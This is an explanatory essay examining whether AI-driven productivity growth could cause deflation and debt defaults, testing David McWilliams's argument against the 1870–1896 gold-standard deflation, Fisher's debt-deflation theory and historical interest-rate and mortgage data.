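# Could AI-driven productivity growth cause deflation, and would debt deflation follow?

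## The question: cheaper production, falling prices and debts fixed in money

Deflation is a sustained fall in the average price of goods and services. Apart from Japan, rich countries have seen little of it since the Second World War, and their governments have mostly worried about inflation. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in the subject. If AI makes a large share of work much cheaper within a few years, prices might fall as they did between about 1870 and 1895, when railways, steel and farm machinery spread. Households, companies and governments would still owe the same repayments on their existing debts. In 1933 the American economist Irving Fisher argued that falling prices can then lead to further falls, because they make debts harder to repay and debtors' efforts to repay push prices down again. Economists call this process debt deflation.

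Many people who expect AI to hold prices down regard it as good news. According to Fortune (2026), investors such as Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla foresee a long decline in inflation that would keep interest rates low for years. A much bleaker version comes from the Irish economist David McWilliams (2026), in *The first victim of AI is the economy. Welcome to the 2030s*, a column that the Irish Times published on 1 August. McWilliams had forecast a crash in AI shares the previous November, as Lichtenberg reported in *One of the world’s most popular economists* (2025), but at that time expected the United States to come through it well. The column, which McWilliams also put on his own website as *AI will bring bankruptcies, bank failures and chaos in international financial sector*, goes a good deal further. Its argument has six steps:

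1. AI lets firms produce more with less, so costs fall. (Prices)
2. Lower costs bring prices down across the board. (Prices)
3. Wages fall too, and further than in earlier waves of technology, because machines take over the work of wage earners. (Incomes)
4. Debts stay at the sums that borrowers agreed to repay. (Contracts)
5. Borrowers with smaller incomes stop paying. (Incomes)
6. Lenders bear the losses, and banks fail. (Lenders' balance sheets)

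McWilliams puts the public and private debt at stake worldwide at $353 trillion, up $29 trillion in a single year. The precedent for AI-driven deflation is the period from 1870 to 1900, when McWilliams says wages and prices fell constantly across the globe. A slump in AI shares would probably come before the deflation, as a slump in railway shares did in 1873.

The argument is weakest between steps 2 and 3. McWilliams covers this in one sentence: "As prices fall, driven by productivity, wages fall too." But a firm whose costs fall because each worker produces more can cut its prices without cutting wages. Suppose a baker makes 100 loaves a day, which sell for $2 each. A better oven raises output to 125 loaves, and the price falls to $1.60. The bakery still takes in $200 a day, so it can pay the baker the same wage, which now buys more bread. Salerno, in *An Austrian Taxonomy of Deflation*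 (2003), makes the general point that with a fixed supply of labour, money wages can stay the same while the amount of goods they buy increases.

McWilliams's second reason for expecting lower wages is that AI will replace many workers outright. This reason is stronger because it does not depend on prices. A clerk who loses a job to software will struggle to pay the mortgage whether prices are falling, flat or rising. The column therefore combines a claim about prices with a claim about earnings, and either could come true without the other.

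### One price and the price level

The price level is the average price of goods and services, as measured by a broad index. In Canada, for example, the statistical office calculates every month what a typical household's basket of items such as food, shelter, clothing and haircuts would cost. The Bank of Canada (2025) explains that this total is the price level and that inflation is its percentage change over a year.

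The St. Louis Fed's *Inflation, Disinflation and Deflation* (2023) illustrates the three terms with a basket of goods that costs $10 after a year of 4 per cent inflation. If inflation rises to 5 per cent, the basket costs $10.50 a year later. If inflation slows to 3 per cent, the basket costs $10.30, which is disinflation because prices are still rising, but more slowly. Deflation occurs only if the basket gets cheaper, say by 1 per cent to $9.90, and keeps getting cheaper.

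Much of the talk about AI as a "deflationary" technology is really about disinflation, in which prices still rise but more slowly. The difference matters for debtors because under disinflation the sum they owe still loses purchasing power every year, only more slowly. Most central banks in rich countries have an inflation target, often 2 per cent. By the St. Louis Fed's rule of thumb, a fall of half a percentage point in yearly productivity growth raises inflation by about half a point, if nothing else changes. The same rule implies that yearly productivity growth would have to rise by more than two percentage points to turn 2 per cent inflation into deflation, if the central bank did not respond. The St. Louis Fed adds that a central bank should be able to offset such a trend.

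A fall in the price of one product, however steep, is not in itself deflation. Bernanke (2002), in *Deflation*, a speech given as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, defined deflation as a general decline in prices. Prices in one industry may drop because its productivity is rising faster than elsewhere, but this is deflation only if broad price indices also keep declining. Computers are the standard example. Salerno cites a mainframe that sold for $4.7 million in 1970, when by 2003 a personal computer twenty times as fast cost less than $1,000. Between 1980 and 1999, the quality-adjusted price of personal computers fell by more than 90 per cent and yearly shipments grew from 490,000 to over 43 million, while the US price level kept rising.

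McWilliams's historical figures are each the price of a single product. American rail freight fell from about 3 cents per tonne-mile in 1870 to 0.75 cents in 1900, wheat from $1.19 a bushel in 1881 to 49 cents by 1894, and cotton from 15 cents to 6. A list of the products whose prices fell most would look alarming in almost any decade of rapid invention.

A change in a single price can have some effect on the index. The Richmond Fed gives the example of a sharp drop in the price of petrol, which can lower measured inflation even if no other price changes. The size of the effect depends on what buyers do with the money they save. Suppose a household spends $100 a week, $10 of it on services whose price AI then halves. The household now has $5 to spare. It may buy more of those services, or more of something else, or bid up the price of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as housing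 in a popular city. It may also save the $5 or put it towards a loan. The overall price level depends on total spending, and economists use different arithmetic to work it out.

### Output, spending and prices

The equation of exchange links the price level to the quantity of money:

money × velocity = prices × output

Velocity is the number of times a year that the average dollar buys newly produced goods and services. The St. Louis Fed's *Money and Inflation Explained* describes the left side of the equation as everything that buyers spend and the right side as everything that sellers receive, and the two must be equal. In the lesson behind that explanation, a teacher auctioned three lots for a total of $30 to an audience holding plastic chips worth a dollar each. The teacher then handed out more chips and auctioned an identical set of lots, which sold for $103.

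AI poses the opposite problem, in which the number of lots goes up. If bidders have the same chips as before, each lot sells for less. If the supply of chips grows along with the lots, prices need not fall. In terms of yearly growth, inflation is roughly the growth of total spending minus the growth of output. An economy whose spending grows by 4 per cent and whose output grows by 2 per cent has inflation of about 2 per cent. If AI raises output growth to 5 per cent while spending growth remains at 4, prices fall by about 1 per cent a year. If spending growth also rises, to 7 per cent, inflation returns to about 2 per cent even though output still grows by 5.

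Step 2 of McWilliams's argument therefore also needs the premise that spending will fail to keep pace with output. The equation cannot establish this, because the St. Louis Fed calculates velocity by dividing the money value of output by the stock of money, which makes the two sides equal by definition. Any forecast has to rest on a view about money and how readily people spend it.

Salerno uses the term growth deflation for the fall in prices that occurs when production becomes cheaper and output grows while the money supply stays fixed. One example is China from 1998 to 2001, when output grew by an average of 7.6 per cent a year and retail prices fell by between 0.8 and 3 per cent each year. The money supply was normally close to fixed under the gold standard, in which money converts into a fixed weight of gold, so the amount of gold limits the amount of money. Selgin (1997), in *Less Than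 Zero*, argues that modern central banks should also let prices drift down as productivity rises. Central banks with a 2 per cent target instead cut interest rates when inflation drops below target, to raise aggregate demand, which is total spending on the economy's output.

Prices can also fall because the left side of the equation shrinks. Bernanke held that almost every deflation has been a side effect of a collapse in aggregate demand, with sellers repeatedly cutting prices to find buyers. AI might conceivably cause such a collapse. Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation* mentions the possibility that the technology leads to sweeping unemployment, which would slow inflation. A 2 per cent fall in a price index can occur under growth deflation or in a slump, but the two have very different effects on people with debts.

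### What makes a debt heavier

Most loans are nominal debts, meaning their repayments are fixed in money whatever happens to prices. The Bank of England's *What is deflation?* gives the example of someone who borrows £100 to buy a bicycle. If bicycles and everything else then become cheaper, the borrower still owes £100, but that £100 now buys more goods than it did when it was lent.

Borrowers do not repay in goods, however. They repay out of money income, which is income counted in current money, before any adjustment for prices. The usual measure of a debt's weight is accordingly the debt ratio, debt divided by yearly money income. A household that earns $50,000 and owes $100,000 has a debt ratio of 2. Three things move the ratio even if the household never takes out another loan: interest adds to the debt, real growth (a rise in the quantity of goods and services that the income represents)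 adds to income, and so does inflation. CORE Econ's *Public debt*, a chapter of an open economics textbook, derives the formula for governments, and Mason and Jayadev (2012), in *Fisher Dynamics in Household Debt*, apply it to households:

yearly change in debt ratio ≈ (interest rate − real growth − inflation) × debt ratio − repayments

Repayments here are everything the debtor pays lenders in the year, including interest, minus any new borrowing, as a share of income. The formula is an approximation. For example, a debt of 2 at 4 per cent interest grows to 2.08 after a year without payments. If money income grows from 1 to 1.03 in the same year, the exact new ratio is 2.08 divided by 1.03, or about 2.019. The formula gives 2.02, which is close enough.

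The table shows three hypothetical economies in which debtors start with a ratio of 2 and pay 4 per cent interest on existing loans. In the last row, they pay the interest every year but none of the principal.

| | Ordinary times | Growth deflation | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real growth | 1% | 5% | −3% |
| Inflation | 2% | −2% | −2% |
| Growth of money income (approximate) | 3% | 3% | −5% |
| Change in debt ratio in a year, before repayments | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
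| Debt ratio after five years of paying interest only | 1.72 | 1.73 | 2.58 |

The debt ratio rises at almost the same rate in ordinary times, when prices rise, as in the growth deflation, when they fall. In the slump, prices fall exactly as fast as in the growth deflation, but the debt ratio rises nine times as fast. To keep the ratio at 2, debtors as a group would have to pay 18 per cent of their income every year in the slump, compared with 2 per cent in the other two economies.

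Money income distinguishes the dangerous case, the slump, from the growth deflation. The real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, does not distinguish them either, because it is 6 per cent in both if people expect the inflation they get. Koenig's *Monetary Policy, Financial Stability*, published by the Dallas Fed, reaches the same result by a different route, concluding that the strain on debtors is equal whether inflation or real growth turns out lower than they expected. Sheedy (2014), in *Debt and Incomplete Financial Markets*, argues on this basis that a central bank should steady the growth of money income, because this steadies the ratio of debt to income.

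The American slump after 1929 fits the third column. Between 1929 and 1933 households and businesses greatly reduced the amount they owed, but their debts still rose relative to national income. Mason and Jayadev attribute the whole increase to the fall in money income, about half of it from lower prices and half from lower output. In a later update by Mason, the household debt ratio rose by 3.7 percentage points a year from 1929 to 1931. Paying down debt lowered the ratio by 5.5 points a year, while interest, shrinking real income and falling prices each added nearly 3 points.

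Growth deflation still has a cost for debtors. If the fast-growing economy in the table had kept inflation at 2 per cent, with interest still at 4, the debt ratio would have fallen by 0.06 in a year instead of rising by 0.02. Lenders gain the difference. Whether that counts as a loss for borrowers depends on what they had reason to expect when they signed. The interest rate partly reflects those expectations, because lenders who foresee deflation can accept a lower rate. The burden falls on borrowers who already have fixed-rate loans, since their rates don't adjust.

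Interest rates on new loans can adjust for expected deflation only until they reach the lower bound, a level near zero below which a central bank can hardly cut its rate, because lenders would rather hold cash than pay to lend. Bernanke's example is the early 1930s, when US prices fell by about 10 per cent a year and even a loan at zero interest carried a real rate of about 10 per cent. How soon an economy reaches this limit depends on its natural rate of interest, the real rate at which spending matches what the economy can produce and inflation is stable. If expected deflation is 2 per cent, a natural rate of 3 per cent requires the central bank to set a rate of 1 per cent, which it can do, but a natural rate of 1 per cent requires minus 1 per cent, which it may be unable to reach. Whether AI would raise or lower the natural rate therefore matters for debts as well as prices.

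### Who earns and who owes

The debt ratio in the table is an average, so it can improve while the people who owe the money get into trouble. Suppose an economy has a money income of 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to company owners, so the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) is 60 per cent. Workers owe 120, twice their yearly pay, and owners owe nothing. The next year, AI helps to raise total money income to 103, but workers' income drops to 57. If workers pay only the interest on their debts, they still owe 120. The economy's debt ratio then falls from 1.20 to about 1.17, while the workers' ratio rises from 2 to about 2.1.

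McWilliams's own account allows for this, since in it profits and share prices rise during deflation while wages fall. Whether the owners' gains protect debtors in general depends partly on the propensity to consume, the part of an extra unit of income that a household spends. Owners who spend most of their new income keep up the sales from which firms pay everyone else, but if they hold on to it, total spending may fall short. The average then gets worse too, and the economy moves from the middle column of the table towards the last.

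Whether prices would fall and whether debtors would then default are separate questions, with different evidence for each. Data on prices, output and wages from about 1870 to 1895 show what cheaper production did under a gold standard, and the experience of farmers and other borrowers shows how debtors fared, but that monetary system no longer exists. Fisher's theory and its modern versions describe the conditions in which defaults and falling prices reinforce one another. Statistics from many countries show how often deflation has coincided with lost output, but they combine deflations that had different causes. Models of AI examine whether spending would keep up with output, and their results depend on who receives the new income and how much of it they spend. Current data on inflation, productivity and financial markets can show whether deflation or defaults of this kind have begun, but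 they cover only a few years of AI use. The balance sheets of households, companies and governments show whose debts depend on income that AI could take away.

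## The historical record: prices, output and wages from 1870 to 1895

American prices fell by more than a third between 1870 and 1896, while output almost tripled. The table below uses figures that Bordo and Redish compiled for four separate years in *Is Deflation Depressing?* (2003). Multiplying output by the price level gives money income.

| United States, 1870 = 100 | 1870 | 1880 | 1896 | 1913 |
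|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price level | 100 | 80 | 64 | 89 |
| Output | 100 | 191 | 282 | 582 |
| Output per person | 100 | 147 | 154 | 232 |
| Money income | 100 | 153 | 181 | 519 |
| Money income per person | 100 | 118 | 99 | 207 |

The period from 1870 to 1896 as a whole looks like growth deflation. Total money income rose by 81 per cent, so spending grew, but output grew faster and prices fell. The average American had almost the same money income in 1896 as in 1870, but it bought 54 per cent more.

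Between 1870 and 1880, output grew by 6.7 per cent a year, and money income per person rose even though prices were falling. Between 1880 and 1896, however, output per person hardly grew, and money income per person fell by 16 per cent. The choice of years exaggerates this fall, because the economy was recovering strongly in 1880 and was in a slump in 1896.

Prices fell less in Britain and Germany than in the United States. *Good versus Bad Deflation* (Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish, 2004) puts the fall at between 1 and 3 per cent a year in most countries on the gold standard. Between 1870 and 1890 total output grew by about half in Britain and by nearly 60 per cent in Germany. Industrial production also kept growing from 1873 to 1890, but more slowly than in the two decades up to 1873. Its annual growth rate fell from 3.0 to 1.7 per cent in Britain, from 4.3 to 2.9 per cent in Germany and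 from 6.2 to 4.7 per cent in the United States.

### Why the dates and figures differ

Accounts of the deflation start in 1870, 1873 or 1879. The 1870 date mostly reflects when the data begin. World prices measured in gold started to fall in 1873, according to *Deflation, Productivity Shocks and Gold* (Bordo, Landon-Lane and Redish, 2010). The Vienna stock market crashed and banks failed in New York that same year. Studies that begin in 1879 or 1880 do so because the US government, which had stopped exchanging dollars for gold during the Civil War, resumed only in January 1879. Accounts differ less about when the deflation ended. The 2010 paper's statistical tests put the most likely turning point at 1896 in Britain and Germany, 1897 in the United States and 1898 in France.

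American figures that start in 1870 include the decade with the fastest growth and the fastest deflation of the whole period, but that decade is weak evidence that cheaper production lowers the price level. After the Civil War the government withdrew some of the paper money it had issued to restore the dollar's old value in gold. Bordo, Erceg and colleagues (2007), in *Three Great American Disinflations*, class the resulting deflation as a deliberate monetary contraction. By Bordo and Redish's figures, a US dollar was worth about 75 Canadian cents in 1870 and a full Canadian dollar in 1880, while the price level in Canada was the same in both years. The dollar's recovery could therefore account for most of the fall in American prices during the 1870s.

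The measured fall in prices also depends on the index. The economist Robert Shiller's price series falls by more than half, from 12.94 at the start of 1873 to 6.28 in 1896–97, according to Advisor Perspectives' *The Market Crash of 1873 and the Depression That Wasn’t* (2026). The index in the table covers everything the economy produced, including services, and falls by 36 per cent over a slightly longer period. Prices of traded goods fell most, and very unevenly. The German economist Adolf Soetbeer compared the prices of 100 commodities in 1886 with their average for 1871–75. Mining and smelting products were 40 per cent cheaper, farm products 31 per cent and textiles 24 per cent, but tropical fruits only 7 per cent. Statisticians also compiled most of the broad indices long afterwards from patchy records, and errors in them can make a deflation look more harmless than it was.

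Prices fell until 1878–79, rose until 1882–83, fell again to a low in 1886 and then edged up for a few years. In India, which used silver money, they were only about 2 per cent lower in 1880–84 than in 1870–74. No index supports McWilliams's claim that prices fell "constantly across the globe".

### Did wages fall with prices?

Real wages, which measure what a worker's pay can buy, rose over the period. A chart in *The Postbellum Deflation and its Lessons for Today* (Beckworth, 2007) shows American real wages flattening in the 1870s but never falling. Advisor Perspectives, which reproduces the chart, says real wages grew almost as much over the last third of the century as total output, which more than tripled. That seems much too high, given that output per person rose by only 54 per cent between 1870 and 1896, but there is no serious doubt that real wages rose.

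Sources disagree about when American money wages fell. Histories of the 1870s often say that they fell by a quarter in that decade, and by as much as half in parts of Pennsylvania. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, whose *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963) is the standard work on the subject, placed the fall in the 1880s. In their account, as summarised by Bordo and colleagues, money wages rose in the 1870s, when the money stock grew faster than the labour force, and fell in the 1880s, when it grew more slowly. The 18 per cent rise in money income per person between 1870 and 1880 fits their account better. But that income includes profits and rents, and employers may well have cut pay sharply after the panic of 1873.

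The European evidence conflicts too. German factory inspectors reported in 1886 that wages had, if anything, risen. A British royal commission in the same decade found that the condition of the working classes had improved immensely over twenty years. But Bordo and colleagues write that money wages fell in all three countries, and that commodity prices fell even faster.

McWilliams is right that some wages fell, but they generally fell by less than prices, and in some places and years they did not fall at all. When prices fall, a borrower on a steady wage can buy more, but loan repayments still take the same share of that wage. Workers who lost their jobs had no wage with which to repay their loans. One estimate of American unemployment peaks at 8.25 per cent in 1878, and others reach 14 per cent.

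### How gold set the price level

Under the gold standard, the dollar, the pound and the mark were each worth a fixed weight of gold. This tied the price levels of the three countries together. In the textbook account, it worked as follows when one country's production became cheaper:

1. The country's prices fell, and foreigners bought more of its goods.
2. Foreigners paid for part of these purchases in gold.
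3. The gold added to bank reserves, and the country's money supply grew.
4. Prices in the country rose back towards the world level.

Friedman and Schwartz wrote that it would be "hard to find a much neater example" of the price-specie-flow mechanism than the American return to gold in 1879, when gold flowed in and prices rose. *What’s Wrong with the Price-Specie-Flow Mechanism, Part II* (2017), a post on the blog Uneasy Money, disputes their reading and contrasts the mechanism with a simpler one, in which traders buy goods where they are cheap and sell them where they are expensive until prices match. If gold flows caused the rise in prices, the gold must have arrived some months earlier, but Friedman and Schwartz relied on annual figures, which are too coarse to show which came first.

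On either view, no single country could keep its price level far from the world's for long. The world's price level depended on how much gold there was and how much money people wanted to hold. In the 1870s Germany and, in effect, France joined the gold standard, and the United States returned to it at the end of the decade. All of them needed gold for coins and reserves, but the world's mines produced only about 6 million ounces a year between 1870 and 1893. The extra demand raised the value of gold, so prices measured in gold fell. New finds, mainly in South Africa but also in Australia and the Klondike, then raised production, and within a few years prices began to rise.

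The best evidence for the monetary explanation is that prices began to rise after 1896 even though invention continued. American output grew by 4.4 per cent a year from 1896 to 1913, compared with 2.5 per cent in 1880–96. If cheaper production had been the whole cause of the deflation, prices should have kept falling. Instead, they rose by nearly 2 per cent a year, while annual growth in the American money stock increased from 4.9 to 7.8 per cent.

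A simple shortage of money does not explain the deflation either. From 1880 to 1896 the American money stock grew about twice as fast as output, so the equation of exchange implies that prices would have risen by about 2.4 per cent a year if velocity had been constant. Prices instead fell by about 1.4 per cent a year, so velocity must have fallen by almost 4 per cent a year, presumably because Americans were keeping more of their wealth in bank deposits as banking spread. Gold may still have been scarce relative to the amount of money people wanted to hold, but the growth of the money stock alone is not enough to establish this.

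### Wells and the case for cheaper production

Contemporaries argued about the cause while prices were still falling. In 1889 David Wells, an American economist and the government's former special commissioner of revenue, made the best-known case that technology was the cause. Wells examined the main traded goods one by one to find out why each had become cheaper. Wheat was coming from newly settled land and cost less to ship. Cheaper iron and steel had lowered the cost of rail transport, and better engines, fuel savings and a glut of ships had lowered the cost of sea transport. New furnaces produced more and better steel with less labour. Cotton-mill spindles turned 4,000 times a minute in 1874 and 10,000 times a minute in 1885. The price of jute fell by about a third between 1874 and 1886, and India's exports of it nearly doubled between 1876 and 1883. Wells found causes like these for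 almost every product, so he saw no need to include gold in his explanation.

Wells then turned to goods and services that had not become easier to produce. He argued that a shortage of gold would act on all prices at once, much as gravity acts on all objects, so if gold had become more valuable, a gold coin should have bought more of these too. But it bought no more hand-woven lace, cut glass, gloves, horses, eggs, potatoes or housing than before, and it bought less domestic service and less manual and professional labour.

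Wells's test is clever, but it settles less than he supposed. Suppose a metre of cloth costs $2 and a haircut $1, and a new machine halves the labour that cloth requires. The price of cloth relative to haircuts then has to halve, or weavers would earn far more than barbers for the same time. Cloth could fall to $1 while haircuts stay at $1, or cloth could stay at $2 while haircuts rise to $2. The machine determines the ratio between the prices, and total spending determines which outcome occurs. Wells showed convincingly that technology had changed the ratios. But hand-woven lace will keep its price as machine-made cloth gets cheaper if money income per person stands still while an economy grows, and under the gold standard the money supply had a large part in holding money income down.

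Wells also denied that gold was scarce. He accepted Soetbeer's estimate that yearly gold production had dropped by a quarter between the early 1850s and the early 1880s, but pointed out that the gold in treasuries and major banks had almost quadrupled between 1850 and 1885. Cheques, banknotes and bank credit had reduced the need for coin. Interest rates had fallen in Germany, Italy and the United States, whereas a shortage of money should have raised them. The interest-rate evidence is the weakest part of his case, since rates also fall when lenders expect deflation.

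Wells also cited prices in India, which had hardly changed, and attributed this to the country's distance from recent industrial progress. Advocates of the monetary explanation could use the same figures to support their own view. India's money was silver, which had lost a good deal of its value against gold since the early 1870s. Prices had therefore held steady in silver, which was plentiful, while falling in gold, which was in demand. Britain set up a commission on gold and silver in 1886, and two years later its twelve members split evenly. Six attributed the fall in prices mainly to causes other than the precious metals. The other six replied that production had been getting cheaper since the world began, so cheaper production could not explain an abnormal fall that had started only when the old link between gold and silver broke.

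### A statistical attempt to separate the causes

More than a century later, Bordo and colleagues tried to measure how much each cause had contributed. Their three-stage analysis used yearly figures for the money stock, output and prices in the United States, Britain and Germany from 1880 to 1913.

First, they estimated equations that predict the change in each variable from the changes in all three over the previous two years. Economists call the unpredicted part of each year's change a shock.

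Next, they sorted the shocks into three kinds. The yearly figures do not say whether a surprise fall in prices came from a new machine or a shortage of gold, so the sorting depends on assumptions about lasting effects:

- A money supply shock can change money, prices and output permanently.
- A supply shock, such as a new technology, can change output permanently but prices only for a time.
- Any other demand shock, such as a burst of spending, has no permanent effect on prices or output.

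Finally, they recalculated each country's history as if only one kind of shock had occurred, and compared the result with what actually happened. If the path of prices with only money shocks is close to the real one, money shocks account for most of the change in prices.

In Britain, Germany and the United States, supply shocks lowered prices for a while, but only by negligible amounts. Supply shocks explain almost all the changes in output in Britain and Germany and most of those in the United States, where money also made a noticeable difference in a number of years. Bordo and colleagues conclude that better supply and tighter money both lowered prices, that tight money did little harm to output, and that the deflation was "primarily good". They suggest that firms and workers adjusted prices and wages quickly, so a shortage of money mostly lowered prices rather than production.

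The problem is the method's assumption that only a money shock can lower prices permanently. This is reasonable for one country, because in the textbook mechanism a country that becomes more productive attracts gold until its prices return to the world level. But if railways, steel and steamships make production cheaper in every country on gold at the same time, those countries cannot all draw extra gold from one another. World prices fall and stay down until miners find more gold. The method would count this lasting fall as a money shock, even though worldwide technology caused it. Bordo and colleagues acknowledge that their money shock can also be interpreted as a shock to the world price level. They also found that supply shocks tended to hit the three countries together, which is what common technology would produce.

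The study's equations give each country its own average rate of price change, with a break in 1896, and the shocks explain only departures from that average. A steady fall of 1 or 2 per cent a year would be part of the average, whatever its cause. The study is therefore more informative about why the rate of decline varied from year to year than about why prices fell for two decades.

A version of the model that includes the world's gold stock only partly supports the monetary explanation. In the long run, 1 per cent more gold raised prices by 1 per cent and left output unchanged, as theory predicts. But changes in gold explained little of the movement in prices over the full period, and in the years to 1896 changes in gold and in each country's own money supply both helped explain it. In the model, extra gold immediately lowered prices, but Bordo and colleagues suspect that the causation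 ran the other way, with low prices increasing the supply of gold.

The finding about output is more reliable, because the assumptions allow money shocks to affect output. It still needs qualifying, because extra money raised output considerably in the short run in all three countries, and a small part of the gain lasted in the United States and Britain. The results of the 2010 study, which adds France, are more mixed. Money had no lasting effect on output in the European countries, but the United States had both good and bad deflation.

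Bordo and Redish applied a similar method to the United States and Canada from 1870 to 1913, and the Canadian results complicate the pattern further. At a five-year horizon, supply shocks account for about 77 per cent of the uncertainty about American output and money shocks for 13 per cent. In Canada the shares are 76 and 18 per cent, and there money shocks had a lasting effect on output. They suggest that Canadian banks, which held fewer reserves and made proportionately more loans, may have passed monetary shocks on to borrowers more strongly. Money shocks account for over 80 per cent of the uncertainty about prices in both countries, but Bordo and Redish note that the American figure is largely a result of their assumptions. They conclude that dividing deflation into good and bad is too simple for this period, because supply and money shocks lowered prices at the same time.

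### Slumps, recovery and the years after 1896

Beckworth examines whether the American experience supports the idea that deflation can be harmless. The study's figures show output rising every year until the 1890s. A commentary in Advisor Perspectives uses this to argue against the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed, whose book *1873* (2026) calls the period the first Great Depression. The commentary describes the American case as a deflationary boom, but accepts that Britain, where share prices fell by more than 30 per cent over seven years, may have had something closer to a long depression.

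Long and severe slumps interrupted the growth of this quarter-century. The National Bureau of Economic Research dates one American recession from October 1873 to March 1879, the longest on its list. Manufacturing output fell by about 10 per cent between 1872 and 1876, and iron and steel output by 45 per cent. Another panic followed in 1893. According to *Recoveries from Financial Crises* (Bent, 2022), a sustained American recovery came only in 1897, when the price of wheat surged.

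These slumps do not show that cheaper production was dangerous. Pender's *Is Deflation Cause For Panic?* uses monthly American data on prices, output and bank panics to separate deflation caused by weaker demand from deflation caused by improved supply. A drop in aggregate demand made a panic between 3.4 and 8.4 per cent more likely, while a deflationary improvement in supply had no significant effect. Unlike Bordo and colleagues, Pender distinguishes the shocks by the direction in which prices and output move, a method that allows a supply shock to lower prices permanently. Both approaches find supply-driven deflation harmless, which somewhat strengthens that conclusion.

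Growth after 1896, however, suggests that deflation may have made a difference. Once prices began to rise, American output per person grew by 2.4 per cent a year, compared with about 0.2 per cent between 1880 and 1896. In Canada, growth in total output rose from 2.4 to 6.5 per cent a year. Part of the American acceleration reflects measuring from a slump, and part of the Canadian one came from the settlement of the West, which brought in immigrants and foreign capital. The 1870s also do not fit a simple link between deflation and slow growth, since American growth was fastest in that decade, when prices fell fastest.

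It is hard to separate coincidence from cause statistically when there is only one worldwide deflation of this kind to study. The United States, Britain, Germany and Canada are not four independent tests, because they shared a gold supply, markets and much of their technology. Bordo and Redish judge the link between rising prices and faster growth to be more coincidence than causation, because money shocks explain little of the variation in output in their results. They leave open one way deflation could have held back growth before 1896, which is through contracts fixed in money, especially debts, of which farmers and railways had many.

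## The historical record: what falling prices did to debtors before 1896

American farmers with mortgages owed a fixed sum, while the crops they sold to repay it were getting cheaper. Whether this ruined a farmer depended on the size of the harvest as well as its price. Suppose a farmer borrows $1,000 at 8 per cent when wheat sells for $1 a bushel and the farm grows 1,000 bushels a year. The price of wheat then halves. The actual fall between 1881 and 1894 was somewhat larger.

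| | Start of the loan | Price halves, same crop | Price halves, crop doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a bushel | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Crop in bushels | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Money income | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Yearly interest in bushels | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| Interest as a share of the crop | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| Debt ratio | 1 | 2 | 1 |

After the price of wheat halves, the lender's interest is worth twice as much wheat, whatever the size of the crop. A farmer whose crop has not grown must give up twice the share of it to pay the interest, and now owes two years' income instead of one. A farmer who has doubled the crop through better methods gives up the same share as before and is no closer to default. But that farmer has missed a gain, because at the old price the larger crop would have halved the ratio of debt to income.

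Better methods usually cost money, though, and a farmer might need another loan to buy a reaper or more land. Farmers who could not adopt the new methods still had to sell at the lower price caused by other farmers' bigger harvests. Growth deflation in the economy as a whole could therefore leave them in the middle column.

### Did lenders and borrowers foresee the fall in prices?

Fisher, in *Appreciation and Interest* (1896), argued that falling prices need not hurt borrowers if both sides of a loan expect them. In his example, wheat costs $1 a bushel today and everyone knows that it will cost 96 cents in a year. Someone who borrows $100 at 8 per cent will owe $108, which will then buy 112.5 bushels. Interest of 8 per cent in money is therefore 12.5 per cent in wheat. In general:

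1 + interest in wheat = (1 + interest in money) × (1 + rise in the value of money, measured in wheat)

If the lender and borrower want the loan to cost 8 per cent in wheat, they can agree on about 3.7 per cent in money, and the borrower then loses nothing from the fall in price. Some lenders did think in these terms. In 1895 a group of bankers offered the US government a loan at 3 per cent if it promised repayment in gold, or at 3¾ per cent if it promised only "coin", which might turn out to be silver.

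Fisher compared periods of rising and falling prices to find out how far interest rates had adjusted. In London the market rate averaged 4.6 per cent in 1853–64, when prices rose by about 0.9 per cent a year, and 2.4 per cent in 1874–95, when they fell by about 2.4 per cent a year. The rate had dropped by 2.2 percentage points, roughly two-thirds of the 3.3 or so needed to offset the change in the price trend. He estimated that English borrowers lost about two-thirds of 1 per cent a year on loans made after 1874, and about 1 per cent on older loans.

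These losses are much smaller than the fall in prices suggests. Money gained 2.7 per cent a year in value between 1873 and 1895, according to a widely used index of commodity prices. If the English rate of loss had applied to all American debts, which came to at least $20 billion, debtors would have lost about $130 million a year, or roughly 1 per cent of national output. Fisher thought the actual American figure was probably lower.

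In New York, interest on short business loans, measured in goods, rose from 4.1 per cent in 1849–57 to 7.3 per cent in 1875–91. Measured in hours of labour, it fell from 7.0 to 4.8 per cent, because money wages held up while prices fell. These figures suggest that during the years of deflation, loans became easier to repay for borrowers whose incomes followed wages, but much harder for those who sold goods at falling prices and had not become more productive.

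Fisher's estimates rest on bonds and short business loans, and he accepted that farm mortgage rates adjusted more slowly, so farmers probably lost more. His later figures for Berlin give less support to the idea that lenders foresaw price changes. In Fisher's *The Theory of Interest*, the Berlin bank rate stayed between 3.5 and 4.6 per cent from 1870 to 1896, while the yearly change in prices ranged from a rise of 8.2 per cent to a fall of 5.9. Borrowers paid a real interest rate, measured in goods, of 8.5 per cent a year between 1873 and 1886. The price index swings so widely that the exact real rates deserve little trust, but the figures show hardly any sign that Berlin's lenders allowed for deflation.

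In 1896 Fisher was more worried about new loans than about defaults on old ones. He believed that business owners usually noticed a change in prices before their lenders did. When prices fell, owners expected to earn less money and would borrow only at lower rates, but lenders saw no reason to cut rates far enough. Firms then borrowed and invested less. This could have contributed to the slow growth of American output per person after 1880.

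### Why short mortgages limited the harm

American farm mortgages were much shorter than modern home loans. Snowden (2013), in *Mortgage Banking in the United States, 1870–1940*, summarises a census survey of loans made in 102 counties during the 1880s. The average mortgage lasted 2.7 to 6.6 years, depending on the region, and came to 32 to 44 per cent of the property's value. Interest, including commissions, averaged 5.6 to 9.1 per cent.

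American prices fell by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1880 to 1896. At that rate, a dollar repaid after five years would buy about 7 per cent more than when it was borrowed, and a dollar repaid after thirty years would buy over 50 per cent more. A farmer who kept renewing a five-year mortgage still faced the long-run increase, because the principal stayed the same, but he could get a new interest rate at each renewal. If prices fall by 2 per cent a year and the rate on a $1,000 loan drops from 8 to 6 per cent, the borrower saves $20 a year. Putting that $20 towards the principal cuts the debt by 2 per cent, which offsets the fall in prices.

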